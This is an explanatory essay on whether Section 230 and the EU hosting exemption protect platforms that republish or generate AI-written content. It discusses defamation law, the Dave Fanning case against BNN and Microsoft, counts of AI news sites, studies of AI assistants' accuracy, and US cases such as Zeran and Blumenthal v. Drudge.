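# Intermediary immunity for platforms that republish machine-generated content

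## What is intermediary immunity, and what counts as republishing machine-generated content?

Intermediary immunity is any legal rule that shields an online service from liability for content that other people supply. The service may be a social network, a search engine, a web host or an aggregator, which usually uses software to collect articles from many publishers and show them in one place. Some of these rules protect the service completely, and others only if it meets certain conditions. The two best known are Section 230, which the United States Congress passed in 1996, and the hosting exemption in European Union law. Both date from a time when people wrote nearly all of this content, such as messages and reviews.

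Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have complicated that picture in two ways. Websites now publish articles that models wrote, and aggregators pass them on. Platforms also run their own models, which write headlines, summaries and answers from other people's pages. So a platform may carry a false article that someone else's model wrote, or its own model may produce a falsehood that appeared in no article. People often confuse these two situations, but the case for protecting the platform is very different in each.

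Reuben Binns, who studies AI at Oxford, was quoted on The Enlightened Mindset, a clickbait site, in an article about whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. He could not recall speaking to the site, and the article placed him at Cambridge. A language model had apparently invented the quotation, as Binns and Edwards (2024) recount in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. If an aggregator had republished the article, a second company would have shown readers the same made-up words, quite possibly without anyone at either company having read them.

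Most of the disputes concern defamation, the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation by publishing a falsehood about them (called libel when it is in writing). The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, lists four elements, reproduced in the course reader *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*: a false and defamatory statement about the claimant; publication to a third party without a privilege (a legal excuse for making the statement); fault by the defendant, meaning at least carelessness; and either harm caused by the statement or a kind of statement for which the law requires no proof of harm. English law is stricter on fault. Binns and Edwards note that a libel claim there does not depend on what the publisher intended.

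### Publishers, distributors and conduits

Anyone who repeats a libel is, in principle, as responsible as the person who first made it. Taken literally, that rule would make every newsagent and telephone company liable for the libels it carries. American law avoided this by sorting businesses that carry other people's words into three groups. *47 U.S.C. § 230 and the Publisher/Distributor/Platform Distinction*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains the groups with examples.

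A publisher, such as a newspaper or broadcaster, was legally responsible for a reader's letter in much the same way as for its own reporters' work. It was expected to vet what it printed, so it could be liable for carelessly printing a false letter even if it did not know it was false.

Bookshops, newsstands and libraries were distributors. Nobody expected a bookseller to have read the whole stock, so a distributor became liable only if it kept distributing a book after it knew, or had reason to know, that the book contained a libel. Lawyers call this notice-based liability. In 1959 the US Supreme Court gave a constitutional reason for it, which was that a bookseller who had to answer for every page would stock only what he had inspected, and the public would have less to read.

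A conduit was not liable, whatever it knew. The standard example is the telephone company, which a claimant could not sue even if it knew that a customer's answering machine greeting was libellous and left the line connected. The blog calls conduits "platforms", which is easily confused with today's use of the word. Conduits were generally immune because they could not choose what they carried. The law required phone companies to accept all customers and barred broadcasters from editing the candidate advertisements they had to run. Publishers and distributors could refuse material, so they could be liable for what they accepted.

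### Cubby, Stratton Oakmont and Section 230

In the early 1990s courts had to decide which of these a computer network was. The first case, Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), resembles a modern dispute over an aggregator. CompuServe sold access to an online library of publications and discussion forums. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which allegedly libelled a competitor by calling it a "new start-up scam". A separate company ran the forum, and another wrote the newsletter under a contract in which it accepted total responsibility for the contents. CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before it went live. The federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a newsstand and applied the distributor's standard. It ruled for CompuServe without a trial because nobody could show that the company knew or had reason to know of the statements.

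Four years later, a New York state court reached the opposite conclusion about a rival service. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused a brokerage firm of criminal fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service and had publicly compared its standards to a responsible newspaper's. According to the full opinion, reprinted in Computer underground Digest (1995), Prodigy ran software that screened every posting for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages. Prodigy pointed out that users posted 60,000 messages a day, far too many to read. The judge still ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, because it made decisions about content when it deleted notes for bad taste.

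The two rulings together left a service that moderated worse off than one that did not. Prodigy's filter looked for bad language and could not check whether a claim about a share offering was true, yet having it exposed the company to liability for such a claim. The legally safest course for an online service in 1995 was therefore to delete nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy also finds the reasoning weak, because bookshops and libraries had always chosen their stock without becoming publishers of it. That criticism seems right, but Congress acted before an appeal court had accepted it. The conference report on the 1996 legislation, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), gives overruling Stratton Oakmont as one of the provision's specific purposes.

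Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, whether or not the service moderates. Congress gave services that choose what to carry something close to the protection of a conduit, which had no choice. The European rule is closer to the older rule for distributors. The hosting exemption in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects a service from liability for content it stores for users unless it knows that the content is illegal and fails to remove it promptly.

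### Five ways to pass on a machine-written article

Suppose that a local news site has a language model write its court reports. One report states that a dentist in Ohio committed insurance fraud. In fact she was a witness, and the court convicted her business partner. The news site is the supplier here: the company upstream that produces an article. What happens next can take five forms, which differ in who chose the words that readers see and in who could have caught the mistake. A model cannot be a defendant, so "who chose the words" means which person or company set the model to work and put out the result. (The model's developer is a further candidate. Binns and Edwards think OpenAI a more attractive target for Binns than a clickbait site that is hard to trace and may own nothing.)

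*Hosting* is the oldest arrangement. A user of a social network copies the report into a post, and the network stores and displays it. The supplier, which chose the words, and the user, who chose to repeat them, could both have compared the report with the court record before the network received it. Like Prodigy, the network receives too many posts to read them all first, but it can look into a particular post once someone complains.

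In *ranking*, a news app's software finds the report on the supplier's site and puts the supplier's headline in a reader's feed, with a link. The words are still entirely the supplier's, but the app chose to make them prominent. That may matter most to the dentist, since a feed can bring an obscure page to a very large audience. The supplier could have checked the report, and the app could realistically have asked whether a site that issues hundreds of court reports a day has any editors, and left the site out of the feed.

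*Syndication* puts the full text on the aggregator's own page, under a contract with the supplier. A web portal might show every article that the news site produces under the portal's logo, with the supplier's name in small type. The words remain the supplier's, as Rumorville's words remained its publisher's. But the portal chose this supplier and could have required a human editor in the contract. If the articles pass through the portal's own systems before they appear, it can also hold one back, which CompuServe had no opportunity to do. Both companies can therefore check an article for accuracy before the aggregator shows it (upstream verification), and each may assume that the other is doing so.

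The fourth arrangement is *adding a headline or summary*. The portal shows the supplier's article, but the portal's own model writes the line above it, so the authorship is split. If the model shortens the false report to "Ohio dentist guilty of fraud", the headline repeats an existing mistake. But if the supplier correctly reported that the dentist gave evidence against her partner, and the model still wrote "Ohio dentist guilty of fraud", the falsehood begins with the portal. Only the portal could have compared that headline with the article. The supplier could not have prevented the error and may first see the headline when the dentist's lawyer writes.

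*Generating an answer* departs furthest from what the supplier provided. A reader asks a search engine about the dentist, and the engine's model writes a new paragraph using the court report, a professional register and a page of patient reviews. Text that a platform's own AI writes from other people's pages is called an AI summary, as is the added summary in the previous arrangement. Google's AI Overviews are a familiar example. The platform's model writes every sentence, and it can write a false one even when all the pages are accurate, for instance by attributing the partner's conviction to the dentist. Neither the suppliers nor an editor at the search engine can check the answer beforehand, because it does not exist until the reader asks for it. The company can test its model in advance, block answers on certain subjects, or correct an answer after a complaint.

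In the strict sense, "republishing" means hosting or syndicating content so that the supplier's words reach the reader whole. Ranking repeats a headline and points to the rest. An added headline is new text on top of republished text, and a generated answer may republish only a claim. One company can do all of this on a single screen, so it makes little sense to ask whether the company as a whole has immunity. American courts consider each piece of content separately. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a service can be protected for some of the content on its site and be the legally responsible provider of the rest.

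### Immunity and liability

Whether immunity applies and whether the platform is liable are separate questions. Immunity depends mainly on whose content it is and, in Europe, on what the service knew and did about it. Liability depends on whether the claimant can prove defamation or another alleged wrong. If the portal has immunity for the false court report, the dentist's claim against it fails, even if the error was ruinous to her and easy to spot, and she must pursue the supplier instead. If the portal has no immunity, she still has to prove her case.

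A platform without immunity is not necessarily liable. CompuServe won its case five years before Section 230 existed, and in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) the Supreme Court found a social media company not liable under an anti-terrorism statute without deciding whether Section 230 protected it. A libel claim over the fake quotation attributed to Reuben Binns might also fail regardless of immunity, because the invented words, about robots mimicking emotions, do not denigrate him. He would have to argue that appearing on a dubious website lowers his standing. The European Union's Digital Services Act explicitly separates immunity from liability. Its exemptions determine only when a provider cannot be held liable, while other EU or national law determines when it can.

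Immunity is valuable to a platform that would win anyway mostly because it makes winning cheaper. Nearly all federal rulings on Section 230 up to September 2009 came before trial, according to a study that the Congressional Research Service cites, though some came only after the parties had paid to gather evidence. How early a platform can count on ending a case is now in dispute. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Meta must wait until the end of its case to appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss claims against it. Judge Nguyen (2026) explained in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit".

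Critics think the Ninth Circuit's ruling severely weakens Section 230. Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that Meta can afford to wait but smaller services cannot, so they will take down lawful posts to avoid being sued. Mike Masnick, in a post collected on Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* page on the blog Techdirt, points to the statute's wording that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen read that phrase as Congress repeating itself to be safe.

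The ruling is narrower than the alarm about it suggests, because a trial judge can still dismiss a weak claim at the start. But if the judge refuses, a small aggregator that should win under Section 230 may have to pay for the whole lawsuit before an appeals court will consider its immunity.

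## How do false machine-written stories reach readers, and how common are they?

On 11 October 2023 MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carried a story headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". The photograph showed Dave Fanning, an Irish disc jockey and talk-show host who had nothing to do with the trial. The accused was another broadcaster, who was later acquitted. MSN had taken the story from BNN Breaking, a news site registered in Hong Kong that relied on AI to write its articles. This is the closest real case to the invented one of the Ohio dentist, because an aggregator syndicated a supplier's article that led readers to believe the wrong person was accused of a crime.

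### How the story got onto MSN

Most of what the public knows about BNN comes from The New York Times' *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* (2024), an investigation that draws on former employees and their WhatsApp messages. Gurbaksh Chahal, who had made millions in online advertising, founded the site in 2022 and staffed it mainly with inexperienced freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Nigeria. Two of them said they uploaded other outlets' articles to an AI tool, which paraphrased them for BNN to publish.

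At first the staff had to check the results by hand. Output then grew to hundreds and sometimes thousands of stories a day, more than they could check, and Chahal told one employee to focus on widely read stories, such as those that MSN republished. If that instruction was already in force in October 2023, the Fanning story got past a check meant for stories like it. The tool had also begun to attach employees' names to stories at random. Kasturi Chakraborty, whose byline was on the Fanning story, said that AI had generated it and that BNN ran it because the trial was trending.

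The report that BNN paraphrased did not name the accused, because a court order forbade it. The Times reporters infer that the software then matched the text with a generic picture of a prominent Irish broadcaster. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, BNN's own text stated that the accused man's identity was "withheld due to legal restrictions". Anyone who glanced at the page could therefore have noticed the problem without knowing about the trial, because a story about a man who could not legally be identified was illustrated with a man's face.

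Microsoft republished BNN's articles under licence and split the advertising revenue with it, as it did with Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. The story stayed for hours on the default homepage of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland. Microsoft told the Times that automated systems and human reviewers choose what appears on MSN, but did not comment on how this story came to be featured. There had been warning signs about BNN, such as individual journalists apparently publishing long articles several times a minute. But The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian had all linked to BNN's stories, so Microsoft was not alone in taking it for a normal news outlet.

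### What the Irish court has decided

Fanning's solicitor, Paul Meagher, contacted Microsoft, and the story came down on 12 October, the day after it appeared. That speed could help Microsoft under the EU hosting exemption, which depends on prompt removal. The Irish Times reported that Meagher wrote to BNN in November at an email address Microsoft had given him for the site. BNN never answered him.

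Fanning sued BNN, Microsoft Corporation and its Irish subsidiary, Microsoft Operations Ireland. He claimed that readers would have understood the article to mean that he was a criminal who had engaged in sexual acts with minors. The Irish subsidiary's lawyers accepted the court papers. Fanning needed the High Court's permission to serve the other two defendants, which were outside the European Union, and Mr Justice Cian Ferriter heard that application on 15 January 2024.

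In BNN's absence, the judge allowed it to be served at its Hong Kong address. He put off the decision about Microsoft Corporation for a week because he had seen no initial evidence that the parent company had itself published the article anywhere or was legally responsible for what Microsoft published from Ireland. Microsoft's lawyers had written that the Irish subsidiary was responsible for articles available to users in Ireland. The subsidiary proposed to argue that it was only an intermediary under the e-commerce directive, the 2000 EU law that then contained the hosting exemption. Fanning's barrister, Garrett Cooney, replied that the court would need to know who writes and selects the content on MSN.

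No ruling on the adjourned application has been reported, nor any judgment or settlement, and the parties may have ended the case privately. The Law Society of Ireland's *Law inadequate to AI challenges, DSBA webinar hears* summarises a review of AI and defamation that the barrister Michael O'Doherty gave at a Dublin lawyers' webinar in April 2026. His examples of court cases came from the United States and Canada. He thought the hosting defence might be of limited use to a platform that generates content itself, and said nobody had yet tested this.

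In the month that Fanning sued, BNN published a story accusing him of "desperate tactics in money hustling lawsuit". It stopped publishing in April 2024 and deleted its content, and Microsoft said it had ended the licence. Within about a week, Chahal's operation moved to a new site, TrimFeed, which shut down after a Times reporter told him the investigation was about to appear. Fanning may therefore have permission to serve papers on an organisation with no assets left to collect. If Microsoft is immune, he could win on every factual point and still have no defendant able to pay him.

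### Whose software made the mistake?

No court has found that AI caused the error, though coverage of the case often treats this as established. Cooney told the judge that his side suspected that someone was using AI to aggregate news articles and that there had been a "flaw". Ferriter answered that this would be "quite a shocking state of affairs" if true, but stressed that he was expressing no view. A subheading in the Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case* attributes the belief to the court, although the article itself reports only that the court heard the theory. The law professor Deirdre Ahern was more careful in *Dave Fanning's AI defamation case is at a new frontier of litigation* (2024), attributing the explanation to Fanning's legal team.

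The malfunctioning "AI aggregator" in the lawyers' theory might have belonged to BNN or to Microsoft, whereas the former employees' account places the fault entirely in BNN's production process, with MSN passing on a finished article. This difference could affect who is responsible. RTÉ's report supports the employees' account, since it describes Fanning's picture as already accompanying the article on BNN's site. But both employees had reason to blame the tool and its owner, because Chahal had fired one and the other had received abusive email over a story that carried her name. If the case reaches trial, BNN's and Microsoft's publishing logs would be better evidence than either account.

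### How many AI-written news sites are there?

The best-known count of AI news sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the data. The Times cited more than 800 sites in June 2024. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) put the total at 3,006, growing by 300 to 500 a month. By July the total was 3,749, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Since that is fewer than 200 new sites a month, either growth had slowed or the July figure was already out of date.

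NewsGuard finds sites with a substantial amount of machine-written content using software from Pangram Labs that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Its analysts then remove the false alarms. A site counts only if it does not clearly disclose its use of AI and an average reader would take its articles for human work. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. The company's March announcement omits this condition, so it is hard to know how much editing a site can do and still be on the list. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the size of the problem, because it sells the list to advertisers who want to avoid such sites.

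Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology site Next, had identified about 75 sites by May 2024 and 1,000 by February 2025. Jordaan reports his total as 15,000 in French alone, four times NewsGuard's figure for 16 languages. Manach checks whether the named journalists exist and how many articles each publishes in a day, and he looks for other sites that share an owner or an advertising account. He does not use detection software because he thinks it too often flags human writing and misses machine writing.

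Part of the gap comes from what each of them counts. Next (2025) included sites that AI had written "in whole or in part", a looser test than NewsGuard's. Many of Manach's sites also belong to link farms, groups of websites that one owner sets up to link to each other and so rise in search results. He says fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of the sites, and about 100 of them run link farms of more than 20 sites. Many of those pages probably have almost no human readers. Part of the steep rise in his total also comes from the time he and his helpers have spent looking.

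Conventional newspapers publish machine-written text too. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran about 186,000 articles from some 1,500 American newspapers, all from the summer of 2025, through Pangram's detector, which classified about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed any use of AI. Pangram staff co-wrote the paper, so the study is not an independent check on NewsGuard's method. A flagged article is also not necessarily wrong, since a reporter may have asked a chatbot to tidy up accurate copy.

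### How many people see them?

Most AI-written sites have few readers until an aggregator picks them up. In France the main route is Google Discover, a feed on Android phones and in Google's apps that recommends articles based on each user's interests, without human editors. Of the 8,900 AI-written sites on Next's list in December 2025, only 251, under 3%, had ever been among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. Yet Jordaan reports that about 250 such sites drew 15 to 16 million visitors a month, roughly a quarter of the French population, and that three-quarters of those visitors were 50 or older.

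A second survey, GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), reports measurements by Médiamétrie, the French audience-measurement company, of 232 mostly AI-generated sites that had either been among Discover's top 1,000 or been recommended by MSN. Nearly 40% of French people had visited at least one of them. GESTE is a trade association of online publishers, whose members lose traffic to these sites, but Médiamétrie's figures are more reliable than an interested party's own estimate. Their weakness is that they count a person who tapped one headline by accident the same as a person who read a false story to the end. The survey also did not check whether the articles were true.

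Waugh (2025) reported in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, that a false British story about new driving licence rules for over-62s may have had 41 million views on Discover. The figure is approximate because it comes from commercial tools that estimate what Discover shows, and each user sees a different feed. Waugh did not establish that AI wrote the British stories, although he describes similar French ones from AI-written sites. Google replied that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover.

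Google told reporters for 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* that it does not focus on whether a person or an AI produced an article. That policy is defensible, since an accurate machine-written weather report does no harm, but it leaves Google's filters to rely on other signals, such as how old a site is and how fast it publishes. Operators can get around the age signal by buying an established site. In *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in September that Brown Brothers Media, which had been doing this on a large scale, had stopped publishing after their investigation for the news site Futurism.

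Other aggregators have had similar trouble with suppliers. NewsBreak, a popular American news app, ran a story about a Christmas Day shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that never happened, and blamed another content source for it. MediaPost's *AI Garages* takes the case from a Reuters investigation, which found at least 40 erroneous stories on the app since 2021. The total may be higher, because the reporters worked from court papers, legal letters and a company memo rather than a sample of the app's articles.

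### Errors that platforms add

In all of these cases the platform passed on somebody else's mistake. Platforms' own software also puts mistakes into accurate reporting.

The best-known example comes from Apple, which began using AI in late 2024 to condense groups of iPhone notifications into a line or two. That December the BBC complained about a summary that appeared under its name and falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. The alert looked like the BBC's own work, but the BBC had no way to see it before it went out. Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

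MSN has also added its own material. In the autumn of 2023, its software placed a poll beside a Guardian article about a woman found dead in a school bathroom, inviting readers to guess whether the cause was murder, accident or suicide. The Guardian told Microsoft that this had damaged its reputation, according to The Millennial Source's *Microsoft's AI news tool is causing chaos* (2023). A poll contains no assertion, so it might not count as a false statement, but the option "murder" could have strengthened any suspicions readers already had about someone.

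Headlines are a more direct risk. In *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, The Verge, a technology news site, complained about the AI-written headlines that Google displays in Discover. According to the article, Google answered that each headline belongs to an overview of a topic that several sites have covered, and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". That answer may not help Google much in a defamation case, because it makes it harder to argue that a publisher supplied the headline.

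The broadest evidence on error rates comes from public broadcasters, which tested AI assistants on the news. In its first test, published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 news questions. BBC journalists judged that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or were not in the article. These two figures come closest to isolating the errors a platform adds, because the journalists could compare each answer with the article behind it.

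For a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The often-quoted 45% includes missing or misleading references, which harm nobody's reputation. The 20% is the relevant figure here, though it also mixes trivial mistakes, such as naming an out-of-date office-holder, with serious ones. The broadcasters chose the questions and marked the answers, so the results do not show how often ordinary users get wrong answers. Both tests used assistants that have since been replaced by much stronger models, so the current error rate may well be lower.

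When an AI answer does not name its source, readers and anyone the answer defames cannot easily tell whether a false claim began with a newspaper or with the model, which matters to anyone who wants the error corrected. In *Audit des nouvelles par l'IA*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested AI models on Canadian journalism and found that 52% of the answers linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When asked to name the outlet, the models did so 74% to 97% of the time.

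### How many of the stories are defamatory?

Nobody has measured how often machine-written articles defame people or companies. NewsGuard and Next count sites, Médiamétrie counts visitors, Russell and colleagues estimate whether a person or a machine wrote an article, and the broadcasters grade answers for accuracy. To find the rate of defamation, researchers would have to draw a random sample of machine-written articles, pick out the damaging statements about identifiable people or companies, and investigate whether each was true, which would be slow and expensive. They would also need a matching sample of human-written articles to learn whether machine-written ones are defamatory more often.

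Some false machine-written stories could damage particular people or businesses. Manach describes one operator whose articles falsely accused hypermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat and rotten food washed with bleach. NewsGuard found an AI-written site that invented a claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. But many of the most widely read false stories, such as the ones about pensions and driving licences, mislead readers without damaging anyone in particular, so a count of false articles would greatly overstate the number of possible defamation claims.

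Even a very low rate of defamatory stories could harm people regularly. If a site published 1,000 stories a day, as BNN sometimes did, and one in 10,000 defamed somebody, the site would defame someone about every ten days. An aggregator that spot-checked 100 of the site's articles would have a 99% chance of finding nothing defamatory.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common false machine-written stories are, because most people who find a falsehood about themselves online never sue. One lawyer complained on LinkedIn that BNN had invented quotations from him. BNN removed him from the story, then backdated it to before the opinion column he believed it came from.

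## Does Section 230 protect a site that republishes an article written by someone else's machine?

Section 230 probably protects a portal that shows a machine-written article exactly as it arrived. An American who sues the portal over a false story about herself must overcome that immunity before a court will consider whether the portal was careless. The leading cases concern human authors (a prankster, a gossip columnist and the writer of an indiscreet e-mail), so the answer depends on the wording of the statute and on how judges have treated people who passed on human writing.

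### What the defendant has to show

The core of Section 230, subsection (c)(1), provides that "no provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as ..." To be immune, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information came from another information content provider.

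An aggregator easily meets Section 230's requirement that the defendant provide or use an interactive computer service. The term covers any service or system that gives multiple users access to a computer server, including news portals, search engines and social networks. A libel claim also treats the defendant as a publisher almost by definition, because publication is an element of libel.

Most disputes are about where the words came from. Under subsection (f)(3), a person or entity is an information content provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing online information, so one article can have several providers. If the portal is one of them, it loses its protection for that article, even if the supplier did most of the work.

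### Who provides an article that no human wrote?

A language model is neither a person nor a legal entity, so it cannot be an information content provider. A claimant might argue that an article created by a model has no provider, and that the portal therefore cannot show that "another" provider supplied it. If that argument succeeded, the portal would lose immunity for a reason unrelated to its own conduct, and it would have more protection when republishing a person's deliberate lie than a model's mistake.

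The definition gives that argument little support. It depends on who is responsible for creating the information, and a company can be responsible for words that none of its staff composed. BNN Breaking, the site behind the false Dave Fanning story on MSN, was an entity and was responsible for its machine-paraphrased articles in any ordinary sense. In copyright law, by contrast, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work, so a machine-written article may have no author under that law and still have a provider under Section 230.

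The nearest precedent is a case about stock data. AOL (America Online), a leading online service of the 1990s, published continuously updated prices for more than 40,000 shares. According to the Tenth Circuit (2000), the figures originated with the stock exchanges and reached AOL through two companies, S&P ComStock and Townsend Analytics. Ben Ezra, Weinstein, a listed company in Albuquerque, sued AOL for defamation and negligence over wrong information about its shares. Presumably no person wrote the false figures, but the court treated the two companies as their providers, and AOL won.

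AOL had also edited the data and contacted its suppliers about errors. According to a case summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the court did not think this made AOL a creator of the figures. An aggregator should therefore be able to tell an AI supplier to correct its articles without becoming responsible for any errors that remain.

A machine-written article may have providers besides its supplier, such as the newspaper whose report the supplier's software paraphrased or, more controversially, the model's developer. The portal does not need to settle which of them is responsible, as long as it is not responsible itself. It also does not matter if the claimant cannot find them, since AOL won Zeran v. America Online, the leading Section 230 case, although nobody had identified the person who wrote the messages.

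The portal's claim to immunity is in serious doubt only if there is no other provider. If the portal licenses a model, chooses the topics, writes the prompts and pays a contractor to run the software, a court could well regard the contractor as the portal's agent and the articles as the portal's own, even though the contractor is a separate company on paper. A supplier that runs its own site, picks its own stories and sells the same feed to several portals is much more clearly "another" provider.

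### Complaints, payment and copying

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, telling buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts and could not change it because he used it to run his business from home. He complained to AOL that day and repeatedly afterwards, but more advertisements appeared, and by 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, failing to screen out later ones and refusing to post a retraction.

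In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), Zeran argued that Congress had mentioned only publishers in Section 230, so a distributor who ignored a warning was still liable, as under the older law. Chief Judge Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, rejected this. He reasoned that a distributor is a kind of publisher in defamation law, and that a service makes a publisher's decision when it responds to a complaint by keeping, editing or removing the message. He added that notice-based liability would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about, since they could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down.

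That reading has had critics ever since. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a commentary subtitled "Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong", argues that the judges read a broad free-speech purpose into a law that Congress designed to encourage screening. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that the law may have left distributor liability in place. The point about wording is fair, because lawyers in 1996 did use "publisher" in both a wide and a narrow sense. But courts across the country have followed *Zeran*, and a portal can rely on it unless the Supreme Court or Congress intervenes.

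Wilkinson's practical argument was that a service could not investigate complaints about millions of messages from strangers. A portal with a few dozen paid suppliers could investigate complaints much more easily. *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, tested whether that difference matters. AOL paid Matt Drudge $3,000 a month, then his only steady income, for his gossip column. It advertised the column to attract subscribers and could remove items or require changes. In August 1997 Drudge reported, and quickly retracted, a claim that the White House aide Sidney Blumenthal had a history of beating his wife.

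Judge Paul Friedman ruled for AOL because Congress had protected services that play "an active, even aggressive role" in distributing what others write. He would otherwise have held AOL liable, since it had editorial rights over Drudge and had promoted him as a source of unverified gossip. The Blumenthals hurt their case by stressing that nobody except Drudge had edited or checked the column, which made AOL look careless but also proved that AOL had not helped to write the column. The ruling is only a trial court's, but it is the closest American decision to MSN's licence with BNN.

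The words must also have been "provided" to the defendant, a condition at issue in Batzel v. Smith. Robert Smith, a handyman, e-mailed a newsletter about stolen art to say that a client, Ellen Batzel, might own paintings looted by the Nazis. Ton Cremers, who ran the newsletter, made small changes and published the message. Smith said he had never meant it to be published. The Ninth Circuit (2003) held that Cremers had immunity only if a reasonable person in his position would have thought the e-mail was meant for online publication, and sent that question back to the trial court. Judge Gould, dissenting, would have denied immunity to anyone who actively selects an item for publication. The majority thought Congress had meant to protect choosing and lightly editing other people's text.

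A supplier that sells articles to a portal intends the portal to publish them, and a site that puts its articles on the open web has already published them. A portal could still fail the Batzel condition if its software displays an unfinished draft that a supplier left in its feed by mistake.

Individuals who copy articles have the same protection. Ilena Rosenthal, who ran an internet discussion group, received an article by e-mail that accused a doctor, Terry Polevoy, of stalking a radio producer, and posted it to two newsgroups. The plaintiffs alleged that she kept republishing messages after being warned that they were false. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the Supreme Court of California held that "user" means anyone who uses an online service, and that the law does not distinguish active users from passive ones. The court acknowledged that the result had "troubling consequences", because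 a person libelled this way can recover only from the original source. So if a social network user pastes the false report about the Ohio dentist into a post, the network and the user are both immune, and the dentist has to pursue the news site.

In *Monsarrat v. Newman* (2022), the First Circuit extended the principle to bulk copying. Ron Newman moderated a neighbourhood forum on the blogging site LiveJournal. When LiveJournal changed its policies in 2017, he copied all of the forum's discussions to another site, and Jonathan Monsarrat sued over posts that he said defamed him. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the court reasoned that Newman had copied the posts "verbatim" and had not encouraged or compelled anyone to write them. Syndication involves the same kind of copying.

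### When the copy is out of date

A Texas case from 2025 shows how a republisher can lose this protection, at least for a time. Frederick Frazier, a state legislator and former Dallas police officer, had pleaded no contest to charges of attempting to impersonate a public servant. In December 2023, the Dallas Morning News and the television station WFAA reported that the police department would discharge him dishonourably. By May 2024, a court had dismissed the charges and his discharge had officially become a general discharge. His lawyer wrote to Paul Chabot, a political opponent, to tell him this. In July, Chabot nevertheless posted the two old articles on his website, FireFrazier.com.

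In *Paul Chabot v. Frederick Frazier* (2025), Chabot claimed immunity because other people had written the articles. The Texas Court of Appeals refused to dismiss the suit. Justice Lewis held that Chabot had not established immunity "as a matter of law" on the limited evidence so far, which leaves him free to prove it later. The ruling is hard to apply to other cases because Lewis did not say which fact defeated the defence. Frazier had relied on the warning, the existence of a corrected WFAA article, and a new headline.

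Under the cases since Zeran, the warning should have made no difference. The headline is a better reason to deny immunity. WFAA had written that Frazier "will be" dishonourably discharged, but Chabot's own headline, "Collin County Rep. Fred Frazier Dishonorably Discharged from DPD", stated it as a completed fact. A federal court in Missouri similarly held in October 2025 that a state senator had no immunity for the caption he had added to somebody else's false post about a shooting.

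In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, law professor Eric Goldman attacked the Texas court's general statement that the law protects someone who "merely passively permits" publication. He argued that publishing is never passive and that courts have protected word-for-word republication before. Goldman is right about the statement, which contradicts Barrett. The decision would be easy to defend if it rested only on the headline.

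The case also shows how republishing old articles could leave a victim with no one to sue, which matters for automated aggregators. The articles may have been accurate when the journalists wrote them and become false only because Frazier's situation changed. If so, republishing them in July 2024 made a false statement that the original publishers never made. If the copier is immune, Frazier cannot recover from it, and he may have no claim against the publishers either. A portal's software could easily do the same by republishing a two-year-old report of a criminal charge after the defendant was acquitted. The wording of Section 230 favours the portal even then, since every word came from someone else, but the victim cannot always sue the original source.

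### Newer limits on "publisher" and "provided by another"

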